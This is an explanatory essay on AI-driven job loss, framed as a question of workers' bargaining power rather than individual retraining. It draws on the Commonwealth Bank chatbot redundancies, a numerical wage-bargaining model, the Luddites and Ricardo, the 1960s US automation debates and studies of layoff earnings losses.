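# AI job loss as a question of power rather than individual adaptation

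## Two ways of describing a lost job

Displacement is the loss of paid tasks or jobs to a machine or program, including hiring that never happens as a result. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended displacement to office and customer service work, but people who agree that this is happening disagree about what kind of problem it is. The adaptation account treats it mainly as a problem of helping individual workers retrain, move or cope, while the power account treats it mainly as a problem of who controls production, who takes the gains and who can still make demands on others. Both accounts go back at least to the disputes over textile machinery in the 1810s, and legislators still drew on both in bills from late 2026.

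An ordinary case shows how much the two descriptions can differ. In late July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told 45 customer service workers that it no longer needed their roles because an AI "voice bot" would do the work. One of them, Kathryn Sullivan, was 63 and had worked at the bank for 25 years. According to SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*, she had spent the previous few years teaching a chatbot called Bumblebee how to answer customers, and had expected to move to another post once the scripts and tests were finished.

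On the adaptation account, this is a worker whose skills fit one employer better than they fit the rest of the market. The practical questions are which of those skills another employer would pay for, how long the search will take, and whether a course would shorten it. The account also considers stress, with good reason. Spencer (2026), in *Rethinking the economics of AI*, is hostile to most of what economists write about automation, but accepts the consistent finding that unemployment badly damages people's well-being, beyond the effect of lost income. The bank used the same vocabulary in its first public statement, when a spokesperson told the Australian Computer Society's magazine that technology can change some roles and that the bank would "review the skills we need".

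The power account begins with the managers' decision to replace the team, on which the team had no vote. The savings would go to the bank, which had just made a record annual profit of A$10.1 billion. The workers also lost leverage. The bank had relied on Sullivan to know how to handle a customer's problem, but once that knowledge was written into a script, the bank could use it without Sullivan. Spencer complains that textbook economics leaves this out by treating new technology as a matter of comparing costs, when employers can also use it to deskill workers and weaken their position.

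The bank then reversed the cuts. The Finance Sector Union had taken a dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error* reported that the bank conceded the roles "were not redundant" and apologised. It offered the workers their old role, another post or the redundancy payment, though Sullivan later said that some of the jobs on offer were different from the ones people had lost. The workers' skills had not changed in those few weeks, but the union had made the bank defend its figures. The union could win that argument only because the bot had not taken over the work, and its case would have been much weaker if the bot had been better.

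Forty-five jobs are few in a bank with 37,000 employees in Australia, and they made no measurable difference to its record profit. Larger cuts have followed. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) put the cuts that Australia's four largest banks had made or planned since September 2025 at about 6,000, including jobs moved overseas. Prokerala's *Uber trims 10 pc of customer service staff amid AI efficiency push* (2026) reported that Uber cut nearly 10 per cent of its customer service staff in July 2026, the first time it had directly linked layoffs to its AI strategy. Gibson's *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (2026) reported a survey of 275 service leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which only 21 per cent had cut human agents because of AI, by 16.7 per cent on average. If every organisation counts equally, that is roughly 3.5 per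 cent of agents, not counting people whom employers never hired.

### Fungibility and redundancy

Fungibility is how easily an employer can replace a worker with another worker or a machine without loss. It affects pay because it reduces workers' leverage. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of work by the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, workers are strong when they have other jobs to go to and when their leaving would cost the employer a lot. If a replacement is available, their leaving no longer costs the employer much, even if they still have other jobs to go to.

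Replacing one worker with another is the older practice. Sullivan and her colleagues had watched the bank send technology jobs overseas the year before and feared theirs would follow. It had not occurred to them that the chatbot could do the whole job. Being replaced by a machine has the same effect on the person who leaves. But a replacement in Bangalore earns a wage, can join a union and can ask for a raise next year, whereas the payment for a program goes to whoever owns it or rents it out.

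The first kind of swap can make the second easier. Allegra Lab's *Being Fungible*, an anthropological essay, describes an airport bus driver whose employer planned to bring in self-driving vehicles and had already reorganised the human job to suit them, with a screen in the cab timing every circuit. "They only want us from the neck down," the driver said. The essay builds a great deal on this single conversation, but the sequence is plausible, because an employer that has standardised a job so that any driver can do it has also specified much of what a machine would have to do. Scripts for call-centre staff have the same effect.

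Employers can also be wrong to believe that workers are interchangeable. The Commonwealth Bank was wrong about this, and the Swedish payments company Klarna rehired some of the service staff it had replaced with chatbots.

Redundancy means not being needed, a sense of the word that the economist David Ricardo brought into the argument about machinery. It can occur at three levels. When one employer no longer needs a role, the worker can take the same skills to another employer. When a whole industry no longer needs those skills because every employer has the same machine, the worker has to start again in another field, usually for less pay. If the economy as a whole no longer needed people's work, there would be no other field to move to, and people would live on what they owned or what others chose to give them. Several writers argued in 2025 that this could happen. Retraining is a sensible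 response to the first level and often to the second, but it would not help at the third because there would be no jobs to retrain for.

### A bargaining example

A numerical example shows how fungibility and redundancy connect. Suppose a worker produces 100 for an employer. If the two reach no agreement, the worker has an outside option worth 40, such as another job or unemployment benefit. The employer has nobody else to do the work, so its outside option is zero. Together they have 100 if they agree and 40 if they don't, so agreement is worth 60. If they split that equally, the worker gets 40 plus 30, a wage of 70, and the employer keeps 30.

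Now a supplier offers an AI system that does the same work for 50. The employer could replace the worker with it and keep 50. Without an agreement, the employer would have 50 and the worker 40, for a total of 90, so agreement is now worth only 10. The worker gets 40 plus half of that gain, so the wage falls to 45 and the employer keeps 55. The worker still does the same job, and the employer has not bought the system.

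If the price falls again, to 30, the employer will pay a person no more than 30. The worker will not accept less than 40, so the job ends.

For any AI price *c* between 40 and 100, the wage in this example is (40 + *c*) / 2. As the system gets cheaper, fungibility lowers the wage from 70 to 40. Redundancy removes the job only when the price drops below 40, so employment figures alone do not show the earlier fall in pay.

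The same example illustrates three terms. Bargaining power is a party's ability to get better terms because the other side would lose by walking away. The employer would have lost 30 by walking away at the start, but only 5 once the system was on sale. Rent is income above what is needed to keep a worker, a firm or an asset in its present use. This worker would stay for 40, so 30 of the original wage was rent, and the system's existence alone moved 25 of that 30 to the employer. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. The equivalent for this one job drops from 70 per cent to 45.

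The 25 is also relevant to Spencer's complaint. An employer in this position would gain by paying anything up to 25 to have the system available, even if it never switched it on. When the employer compares costs, it is therefore also calculating what it gains by weakening workers.

Wage-setting in practice is more complicated than this. Many employers post a wage and never negotiate, minimum wages limit how far pay can fall, and the available system may do the work badly. The basic structure is standard, though. In the model that Mengano uses to study trends in bargaining, the wage depends on what the worker produces, the worker's outside option and conditions in the labour market. Byambasuren adds that labour-saving technology improves the firm's outside option, and distinguishes this threat from actual automation, which is all that the usual models describe. Leduc and Liu (2024) likewise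 find that the threat of automation weakens workers in wage talks. In a working-paper version, they also describe an offsetting effect. If an employer can always fall back on a machine, opening a position is more worthwhile, so firms open more of them. In the example, the value of a filled post to the employer rises from 30 to 55.

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, provides some direct evidence for the wage effect. The study combined US household survey data with an index of how easily machines could take over each occupation, and found that the threat of automation lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the technology. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, because unions win workers a larger share of the gain from agreement, which leaves them more to lose. If a union wins the worker three quarters of that gain, the wage falls from 85 to 47.5,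 a loss of 37.5, compared with 25 for the worker without a union. The study predates generative AI, and occupations that are easy to automate are often easy to send overseas as well, so the index may partly reflect the threat of offshoring.

### What each account asks

Two people can accept the same forecast of job losses and still want different laws. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on a technology podcast. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would spread or concentrate and whether displacement would correct itself without policy. They also made different value judgements about whether the transition was desirable on balance and whether harm to some people justified urgent action when the average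 person gained. Across all the pairs of opposing arguments about employment, only 7.5 per cent of the root disagreements were about current facts, while nearly half were about forecasts.

The adaptation account and the power account divide in a similar way, and each brings its own list of questions to a legislature.

| Matter | Adaptation account | Power account |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to automate | How much notice do workers need? | Who can delay, change or refuse the system? |
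| Skills | Which courses lead to jobs, and who pays? | Who owns what workers teach the system? |
| Income | How long should support last during a search? | Who receives the wages that the employer saves? |
| The next job | Which employers could use this worker? | Can this worker afford to turn down a bad offer? |
| The jobs that remain | How do staff learn the new tools? | Who sets the pace, and who does the monitoring? |

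In the bargaining example, measures from both columns can raise the wage. Suppose AI costs 50 and the wage has fallen to 45. If training lifts the worker's output to 120 while the system still produces 100, the wage rises to 55 and stays there until the system catches up. A contract that forbids replacement returns the employer's outside option to zero and the wage to 70, at the employer's expense. Raising the worker's outside option from 40 to 48 increases the wage only from 45 to 49.

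Workers facing replacement may also not choose the right amount of training. In the model of *Artificial Intelligence and Market Power* (2025), where employers have some power to hold wages down, the threat of automation leads some workers to invest too much in skills to keep their jobs, and others to invest too little.

### What workers themselves complain about

When people who have lost work to AI, or expect to, describe what is wrong, they talk a good deal about control and fairness. A study built on workers' experience therefore need not belong only to the adaptation account, even though both cover fear, stress and skills.

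Sullivan's testimony fits both columns of the table. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA's AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, she says that workers need the chance to train for other roles and that consultation should be a legal requirement. The union's programme likewise includes paid time to retrain and fairer redeployment, alongside a say at every phase of AI development, limits on surveillance and a share of the benefits. The Irish Times' *Most financial sector workers believe AI will lead to job losses* (2025) describes a report in which a finance union in Ireland called for consultation before employers expand AI, oversight committees that include staff, and stronger collective bargaining.

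In a 2025 survey by Australia's Finance Sector Union, 70 per cent of respondents thought AI threatened their job security, as did 81 per cent of those at the Commonwealth Bank, according to the union's *AI use doubles but protections remain woefully inadequate*. Half of respondents described monitoring at work as high or very high, and more than half felt that such scrutiny harmed their well-being, as The Australia Today's *Every click is monitored* reported. An employer could respond to this distress with counselling, which treats it as a matter of individual adaptation, or with fewer cameras, which treats it as a question of power.

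A later set of interviews describes jobs that got worse rather than jobs that disappeared. In a union statement carried by the Communist Party of Australia's *Finance workers* (2026), staff describe a rushed rollout with little or no training, and extra hours spent correcting what the software told customers. The union wants regulation and chose which accounts to publish, so they don't show how common the complaints are. But the union also reports that most finance workers see benefits in AI, which suggests its aim was not only to alarm.

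Sullivan took the matter to the bank's annual general meeting in October 2025 and asked what specific measures now protected staff from losing their roles to AI or offshoring. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, said the bank had made a mistake. The chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the priority was to develop and retain as many of its employees' skills as it could.

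## 1811–1966: from the machinery question to retraining

When Sullivan asked about protection at the bank's meeting, Comyn talked about skills. Two centuries earlier, British textile workers had also asked for protection, but nobody offered them retraining. Most of them had no vote, and the law made it a crime for workers to combine to raise their pay. From 1811, bands of them smashed machines at night in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. By 1962, the United States had a federal programme to retrain people whom machines had replaced, and most economists there regarded machinery as a problem of adjustment.

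### What the machine-breakers wanted

The Luddites belonged to several trades with different complaints. In Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire they were framework knitters, who made stockings on a hand-powered frame that was already two centuries old. They wanted higher piece rates and payment in money instead of goods. They also wanted masters to stop hiring people who had served no apprenticeship and selling "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wide cloth. In 1812 the knitters brought Parliament a bill to regulate the trade, which the Commons passed and the Lords rejected.

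The croppers of Yorkshire, skilled men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, did object to the shearing frame, because it did their job. Even so, people in the trade had earlier proposed terms for accepting it. *The Making of the English Working Class* (Thompson, 1963) describes suggestions that owners bring the machines in gradually and find other work for the men, or that Parliament tax machine-dressed cloth at sixpence a yard and spend the money on those looking for work. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) draws similar regional distinctions and argues that later accounts have greatly exaggerated how far the fear of replacement drove the riots.

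The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called the knitters' method "collective bargaining by riot". A strike works by stopping production, but the knitters were scattered across villages, had no strike funds and mostly rented their frames from the firms that employed them. If one knitter refused the rate, the firm could give the frame to another. Nottingham's town clerk reported in 1814 that knitters who owned their frames could hurt a firm by withdrawing their work, but that breaking frames was perhaps the most effective weapon against the other firms. Nobody could work a broken frame, so in terms of the bargaining example, the knitters were reducing the employer's outside option.

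Some machine-breakers chose their targets by who could own the machines. In Lancashire in 1778–80, rioters spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were useful only in factories. Elsewhere, Hobsbawm found little resistance where a new device left the workers' position unchanged. Printers accepted power presses after 1815, and coal hewers accepted blasting.

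The method had some successes. Riots in the Northumberland coalfield in the 1740s won a sizeable wage rise, and riots there in 1765 won miners the right to choose their employer when the annual contract ended. After farm labourers wrecked threshing machines in 1830, farmers did not go back to using them nearly as widely. Hobsbawm admits that nobody can tell how much of this was due to the workers and how much to employers who also disliked the machines. The Luddites were much less successful. The government sent 12,000 troops against them, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime.

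### Ricardo's arithmetic

In 1819 David Ricardo, a financier and the leading economist of the day, told Parliament that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. If a machine put stocking-makers out of work, he had reasoned, the capital that used to employ them still existed, and its owner would use it to employ them at something else. Two years later he withdrew this argument in "On Machinery", a new chapter in the third edition of his main work, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The workers' belief that machines often harmed them, he wrote, "is not founded on prejudice and error".

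He made the case with an imaginary capitalist who farms and also manufactures necessities. The capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers for the year. In an ordinary year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes the profit of £2,000, which is 10 per cent of the £20,000, and has £13,000 left to pay the same workers next year.

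Then the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine for a year while the other half carry on as usual.

| £ | Ordinary year | Year of building | Every year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine at the start | 7,000 | 7,000 | 14,500 |
| Capital available for wages | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Total capital | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Food and necessities produced | 15,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
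| Machine produced | 0 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Profit, all of it spent | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | 13,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 |

In the year the machine is built, the workers still earn £13,000 and produce £15,000 of value, but half of that value is the machine and only £7,500 is food and necessities. The capitalist takes his usual £2,000 profit from the food and necessities, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages. Adding the machine, worth £7,500, and the old buildings and tools, worth £7,000, gives a total capital of £20,000, as before. From then on, the smaller workforce only has to produce £7,500 a year to cover its wages and the same profit.

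The wage fund has fallen by £7,500. If each worker earns what he did before, about 58 per cent of them have lost their jobs. The remaining workers are more productive, as output per pound of wages has risen from £1.15 to £1.36, but wages have dropped from 87 to 73 per cent of what the business produces. Ricardo called total production the gross produce and the part that goes to profit and rent the net produce. He said he had been wrong to suppose that the two always rose together. The capitalist lives on the net produce and has no reason to care if the gross produce halves. Marx, in *Theories of Surplus Value*, admired Ricardo for saying this "consistently and ruthlessly".

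The example shows that the harm is possible, but not how often it happens, and it depends on some strong assumptions. The machine appears suddenly, the capitalist pays for it by diverting money from wages, and he saves nothing. Ricardo conceded that in practice inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings, in which case the demand for labour keeps growing, only more slowly than capital. If machinery also made goods cheaper, the capitalist could save part of his £2,000, and the savings would eventually pay for more workers.

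Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, worked out what else must be true for Ricardo's numerical example to hold. In their reconstruction, the buildings and tools never wear out, the economy is not growing, and the machine is used only on land better than the worst in use. Competition then passes the gain from the machine to landlords as higher rent. The effect on workers depends greatly on how the landlords spend it. If they buy luxuries made by labour alone, at the same 10 per cent profit for the maker, an extra £8,250 of rent pays £7,500 in wages and replaces all the lost work. Ricardo had made a similar point, remarking that workers had an interest in the rich hiring servants instead of buying furniture.

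Ricardo added a case without the fall in total output, which may seem the least realistic part of the example because people usually install machines to produce more. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food given to fifty of them could instead feed horses, which would yield a larger crop. Both the gross and the net produce can rise, and the fifty men still lose their jobs unless the farmer's income grows enough to employ them as well as the horses.

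He did not want the state to discourage machinery, because owners would then take their capital abroad, while machines at home would at least employ some people to build and run them. After showing that workers' fears were reasonable, he defended the use of machinery mainly on the grounds of competition with other countries.

### Cheap parts and spare workers

An employer can save on wages without a machine by dividing the work, as the mathematician Charles Babbage explained in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). A craftsman who does a whole job needs enough skill for its hardest step, and the employer has to pay for that skill even while he does the easy ones. If the job is divided, each step can go to someone with just enough skill or strength for it. Babbage costed each stage of pin-making and found that daily pay ran from fourpence halfpenny for a boy to six shillings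 for the best-paid worker. He calculated that pins would cost nearly four times as much if one highly skilled worker made each from start to finish.

The saving comes partly from making workers easier to replace. Few people can make a whole pin well, but many can straighten wire, so the wire-straightener has little bargaining power. Dividing work also makes it easier to mechanize. Babbage observed that once each process needs only a simple tool, someone can join the tools and drive them from one power source. He applied the same idea to mental work. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, traces Babbage's Difference Engine, a forerunner of the computer, to a French project that had divided the calculation of logarithmic tables among many people. The airport that timed its bus drivers before ordering self-driving vehicles followed the same sequence.

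Karl Marx read both Ricardo and Babbage, and put the conflict between employer and worker at the centre of the subject. He called machinery the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes, and thought one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 solely for that purpose. He exaggerated, but he identified a motive that Ricardo's cost accounting leaves out. Marx also called people who have too little work, or none, the reserve army of labour. Employers draw on them when trade is good, and when it is bad their presence keeps down the demands of everyone who still has a job.

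Marx's argument does not require permanent mass unemployment. Liu (2025) finds in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* that Ricardo, the defender of capitalism, took the prospect of lasting technological unemployment more seriously than Marx did. For Marx, profit came from employing people, and displaced workers became cheap enough for employers to hire again. Their low wages also gave employers less reason to buy the next machine. Workers who kept their jobs did not necessarily work less, because machines save labour "per commodity, not per day" (*Labor, Capital, and Machine*, 2026).

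Marx expected the pressure to hold real wages down for as long as capitalism lasted. It did not do so in Britain, and by the end of the nineteenth century economists had largely stopped discussing the machinery question.

### What happened to wages

The standard reply to Ricardo and Marx is that machinery creates other jobs. Factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new products created industries that nobody had predicted. Mokyr and colleagues find no evidence of large-scale technological unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. They point out that the children of displaced weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators, and describe the transition as largely over within one generation, which is a long time for the weavers themselves. Much of the later case for retraining rests on the hope that one person can make in a few months a move that had taken a family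 a generation.

The reply held for cotton spinning but not for weaving. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 machines had cut this to 300 hours. Many spinners lost their trade. But the cheap yarn needed weaving, which people still did by hand at home, and weavers' earnings rose so high that thousands joined them. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that Ricardo's early optimism came from this period. When the power loom mechanised weaving, spinning was already mechanised, so weavers had no booming related trade to move into.

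Average weekly earnings for handloom weavers fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' earnings rose only from 121 to 124. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought about 281 pounds of provisions around 1800 and 103 pounds by 1818–25, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

The number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, when factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving. This looks more like the bargaining example, in which a cheaper substitute cuts pay long before it cuts employment, than like Ricardo's, in which a machine removes jobs at once. But power looms cannot fully explain the fall in pay. Average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815, and Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. Weaving was also easy to learn, and the trade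 was crowded with people the good years had attracted.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. He entered Parliament in 1819, the year soldiers attacked a reform meeting in Manchester in the Peterloo massacre, and sat on the committee on poor relief. In 1817 he had rejected much the same argument about machinery from the economist John Barton, so it seems reasonable to look for a later event that changed his mind. However, the evidence is circumstantial, and his chapter on machinery never mentions weavers.

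"Learning from Ricardo and Thompson" combines the two because Ricardo wrote about wages and employment but hardly at all about who gave the orders. A handloom weaver at home decided when to start and how hard to work, and the whole family worked around the loom. In the factory the owner decided, and could replace an experienced man with women and children who cost less and were easier to control. Thompson held that weavers resisted the power-loom sheds until poverty left them no choice. By 1820 factory work paid more than handloom weaving, yet most weavers still did not take it. This suggests that they valued their independence highly, though there were also very few factory jobs to take.

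Acemoglu and Johnson conclude from this history that workers share in the gains from new technology only if it creates new tasks for people as well as removing old ones, and only if workers have enough power to claim a share. They argue that both conditions were weak before about 1850 and stronger afterwards, when railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work while unions and voters gained rights. Because these changes came in the same decades, historians cannot tell from the British record how much of the later rise in wages each caused.

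Economic historians disagree about how workers fared in the country as a whole. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. On these figures, the labour share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the profit share rose from 20 per cent to over 40. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent compared with 90. Allen argues that new technology raised the demand for capital, high profits paid for more of it, and wages caught up once there was enough. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s, just as the pause was ending.

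Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, reworked the comparison with newer data and found a much smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820 output per worker rose by about 16 per cent and real wages by about 12. Crafts also objected to Allen's calculation of the labour share. Dividing pay by the price of what workers bought, largely food, shows how well they lived. To measure their share of output, pay should be divided by the price of what the economy produced, including cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper fast. Measured this way, the labour share rose from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44. Profits still took a growing share, but at the expense of landlords. Crafts adds that such rapid population growth would have lowered wages in earlier centuries.

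The weavers' losses are beyond serious dispute, and they show that a trade of more than 200,000 people can be ruined while the economy grows. Whether machinery also moved income from labour to capital across the country depends on which price index one accepts. People who cite the Industrial Revolution as a warning about AI tend to use Allen's figures and seldom mention Crafts's.

### The American automation debate

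The question returned during the Great Depression. Ewan Clague, an American labour economist, predicted in 1935 that machines would displace workers faster than industry could reabsorb them. Edna Lonigan of the US Department of Labor replied in 1939 that unemployment then had "little to do with machines". Within a few years war production had employed nearly everyone, and many economists concluded that the cure for unemployment was more spending.

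In August 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and had just refused to advise a large company on automatic control. He wrote that cheap computers would soon be able to run an assembly line almost without people. He thought the resulting unemployment would come within ten or twenty years and would be disastrous under the existing industrial system. He warned that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the conditions of slave labour, even if the slaves are machines.

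Wiener thought the union could either get into the business of building these machines and secure the profits for workers, or try to have the technology suppressed. Both options concerned who would control the machines, and neither involved retraining. Reuther telegraphed back that he was deeply interested, but his union did neither. Its 1950 contract with General Motors gave members a yearly raise linked to productivity and left production decisions to management. In 1955 it got Ford to top up the unemployment benefits of laid-off workers. Car workers had secured part of the gains from new machinery but had little say over which machines their employers installed. A few other unions bargained over the machines themselves, including the West Coast dockers' union in 1960.

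Unemployment averaged 6.7 per cent in 1961, and President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to keep people employed while automation replaced workers. Congress responded directly with the Manpower Development and Training Act of March 1962. It authorised $435 million over three years for courses, and for allowances that experienced workers with families could live on for up to a year while they trained. Its sponsors intended it for men whose trades machines had made obsolete. Many of these men found work as the economy recovered, and within a few years officials had redirected much of the programme to young people and the long-term poor.

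Economists who supported the Act disagreed about what caused unemployment. Some, led by Charles Killingsworth, thought technology had changed the kinds of workers employers needed, so the unemployed did not fit the vacancies. Kennedy's economic advisers, under Walter Heller, thought there were too few vacancies because people and firms were spending too little. Heller's group wanted a tax cut, and President Johnson signed one in February 1964.

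A month later the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent Johnson a memorandum. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the socialist writer Michael Harrington. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour. An economy that distributed income through jobs would then leave a growing number of people with no claim on what it produced. The committee wanted the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a right. In the meantime, it proposed large public works and a licensing system to control the speed and direction of automation.

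The memorandum comes close to describing the third level of redundancy, where the economy as a whole no longer needs people's work. It was wrong about the timing. Unemployment fell steadily after the tax cut and, with extra spending on the Vietnam War, averaged 3.8 per cent in 1966. A forecast of permanent joblessness was hard to defend when employers were complaining of labour shortages.

Congress had meanwhile set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. Its report of February 1966 concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It found that productivity was growing faster than before the war, but still slowly enough for sensible tax and spending policy to keep people employed. Individual workers would still lose jobs, and the commission recommended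 more education, better job matching and help with moving for them.

It also recommended measures much closer to those in the Triple Revolution. It called for the government to create about 500,000 public service jobs for people whom nobody else would hire, and for Congress to consider a minimum income for every family, perhaps through a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. Reuther and two other union members still complained that the report lacked urgency. Neither proposal became law at the time.

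### Why retraining and growth won

Low unemployment was the main reason. It removed the emergency behind the case for a guaranteed income and seemed to confirm Heller's diagnosis. But the choice had begun to form before unemployment fell. Early in 1964 the labour secretary, Willard Wirtz, proposed to the cabinet a public jobs programme funded by a cigarette tax. Johnson, who had just cut taxes and promised to hold down spending in return, did not take it up.

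People could support retraining for incompatible reasons. Killingsworth's side thought it would cure the problem, while Heller's thought it a useful addition to growth. Employers got trained staff at public expense and gave up no control over their factories. The Act cost little, and it fitted the widespread belief that able-bodied people should work for their income. Gallup found in 1968 that most Americans opposed a guaranteed income, although most also supported guaranteed work. Public employment lost despite this support because it was expensive and private employers did not want to compete with the government for labour.

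Unions might have pressed harder for the alternatives. The AFL-CIO, the labour federation, did ask for a 35-hour week to spread the available work, but Kennedy opposed it. The strongest unions already had contracts that gave their members a share of rising productivity, so changes in ownership seemed less urgent to them. Growth and collective bargaining were protecting workers' income, and retraining was for the people they had missed. This arrangement made sense as long as growth, bargaining and retraining all kept working.

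Harry Braverman, a coppersmith turned publisher, returned to the earlier argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He applied Babbage's principle of buying skill in exact quantities to Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", which had spread through American industry since the early 1900s. Pasquinelli summarises the three steps Braverman found in Taylor. Managers first collect what the workers know and turn it into rules, then move the planning from the workshop to an office, and finally use their monopoly of that knowledge to control each step of the work.

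Braverman thought the same thing was happening to clerks. Computing had begun with a fairly broad range of skilled jobs, and employers were already dividing it between a few systems analysts and a great many people who punched cards. If he was right, employers would keep redesigning jobs to need less of what retraining courses taught, and better courses would not fix this flaw in retraining.

Critics answered that Braverman had idealised the old crafts and paid too little attention to workers who resisted and to employers who found they needed their staff's judgement. Professional and technical jobs were also growing quickly in the years he wrote about. He knew Americans were spending longer in school but did not accept this as proof that their work had become more skilled, since employers could ask for a diploma whether or not the job required one.

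## 1993–2019: displaced workers and automation anxiety

Retraining became the main American response to displacement in the 1960s, before anyone had good figures on how much a lost job cost a worker or how much of that loss a course could recover. Economists began producing those figures in the early 1990s. The figures are the best support for the view that job loss is a matter of individual adaptation. They show that losing a job can lower a person's pay for years, that it hurts some people far more than others, and that certain kinds of help make a difference.

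Most of this research covers layoffs in general. Labour economists call workers "displaced" when they lose their jobs because an employer closes or shrinks, whether the cause is a machine, imports or a recession, and their studies measure what happens to these workers afterwards.

### What a layoff costs

The standard estimate comes from Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*. They had tax records of quarterly pay for one in twenty Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986, and the size of each worker's firm. They selected 6,435 people who had spent at least six years with one firm and left it between 1980 and 1986, when its workforce had shrunk by at least 30 per cent. Most had no choice in firms shrinking that fast, though a few may have resigned or lost their jobs for poor work. They compared these people with workers who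 kept the same employer throughout.

For example, the workers who left in the last three months of 1981 earned $2,804 a year less than the stayers in 1974–79 and $8,008 less by 1986. If the original gap would otherwise have stayed the same, losing their jobs cost them the difference, about $5,200 a year in 1987 prices. Less than half of that loss was a fall in their own pay, and the rest was raises that the stayers received and they did not.

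| Loss as a percentage of 1979 earnings | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,435 workers | 40 | 27 |
| Men | 39 | 26 |
| Women | 45 | 32 |
| Steel and other primary metals | 58 | 40 |
| Finance, insurance and property | 18 | 4 |
| Job lost in Pittsburgh, 1982 | 50 | 34 |
| Job lost in Philadelphia, 1985 | 28 | 19 |

Nearly all of these people had steady work again within eighteen months, so time out of work explains at most a quarter of what they lost. Most of the loss came from lower pay in the next job, and the loss barely shrank after the third year. If it lasted until retirement, it totaled about $80,000 per worker, more than three years' pay.

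People who explain job loss by power can easily overlook the difference between Pittsburgh and Philadelphia. Two workers with the same skills could lose their jobs in the same way, yet one could fare much worse because he lived near Pittsburgh, where steelworks were closing. Displaced finance workers also lost about 25 per cent of their earnings compared with people who kept their jobs in the industry. Their losses seem small mainly because pay in finance was rising fast.

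The overall figure of 27 per cent is probably too low for long-serving workers. Jacobson and colleagues left out the roughly one quarter of displaced workers who never earned a wage in Pennsylvania again. Counting them all as having no income would add about 15 percentage points, though some had moved to another state. But long-serving workers made up only about 18 per cent of layoffs nationally. An earlier version of the study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), also found that pay recovered within three to five years for people who left firms that had not made such deep cuts.

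The reason the loss lasts is harder to establish. Displaced workers may have had skills that were useful only to their old firm. They may also have been paid more than the going rate, because of a union or because the firm wanted better work, or have been underpaid early in their careers in return for higher pay later. A steelworker who loses a union wage has lost a rent, in the sense used in the bargaining example, and may have lost no skill. Unions cannot fully explain the loss, since shop and warehouse workers, few of whom had a union, still lost 29 per cent. But to the extent that the old wage reflected bargaining power, a training course cannot restore it. The most cited evidence for helping individual workers is therefore also partly evidence about power.

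Layoffs damage health as well. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched Pennsylvania pay records to federal death records for 1980–2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after a layoff was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected, and twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. They estimate that a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life if the extra risk never went away. Most of that loss comes from the smaller, lasting increase, because few men die at 40 and even a doubled risk adds few deaths in the first year.

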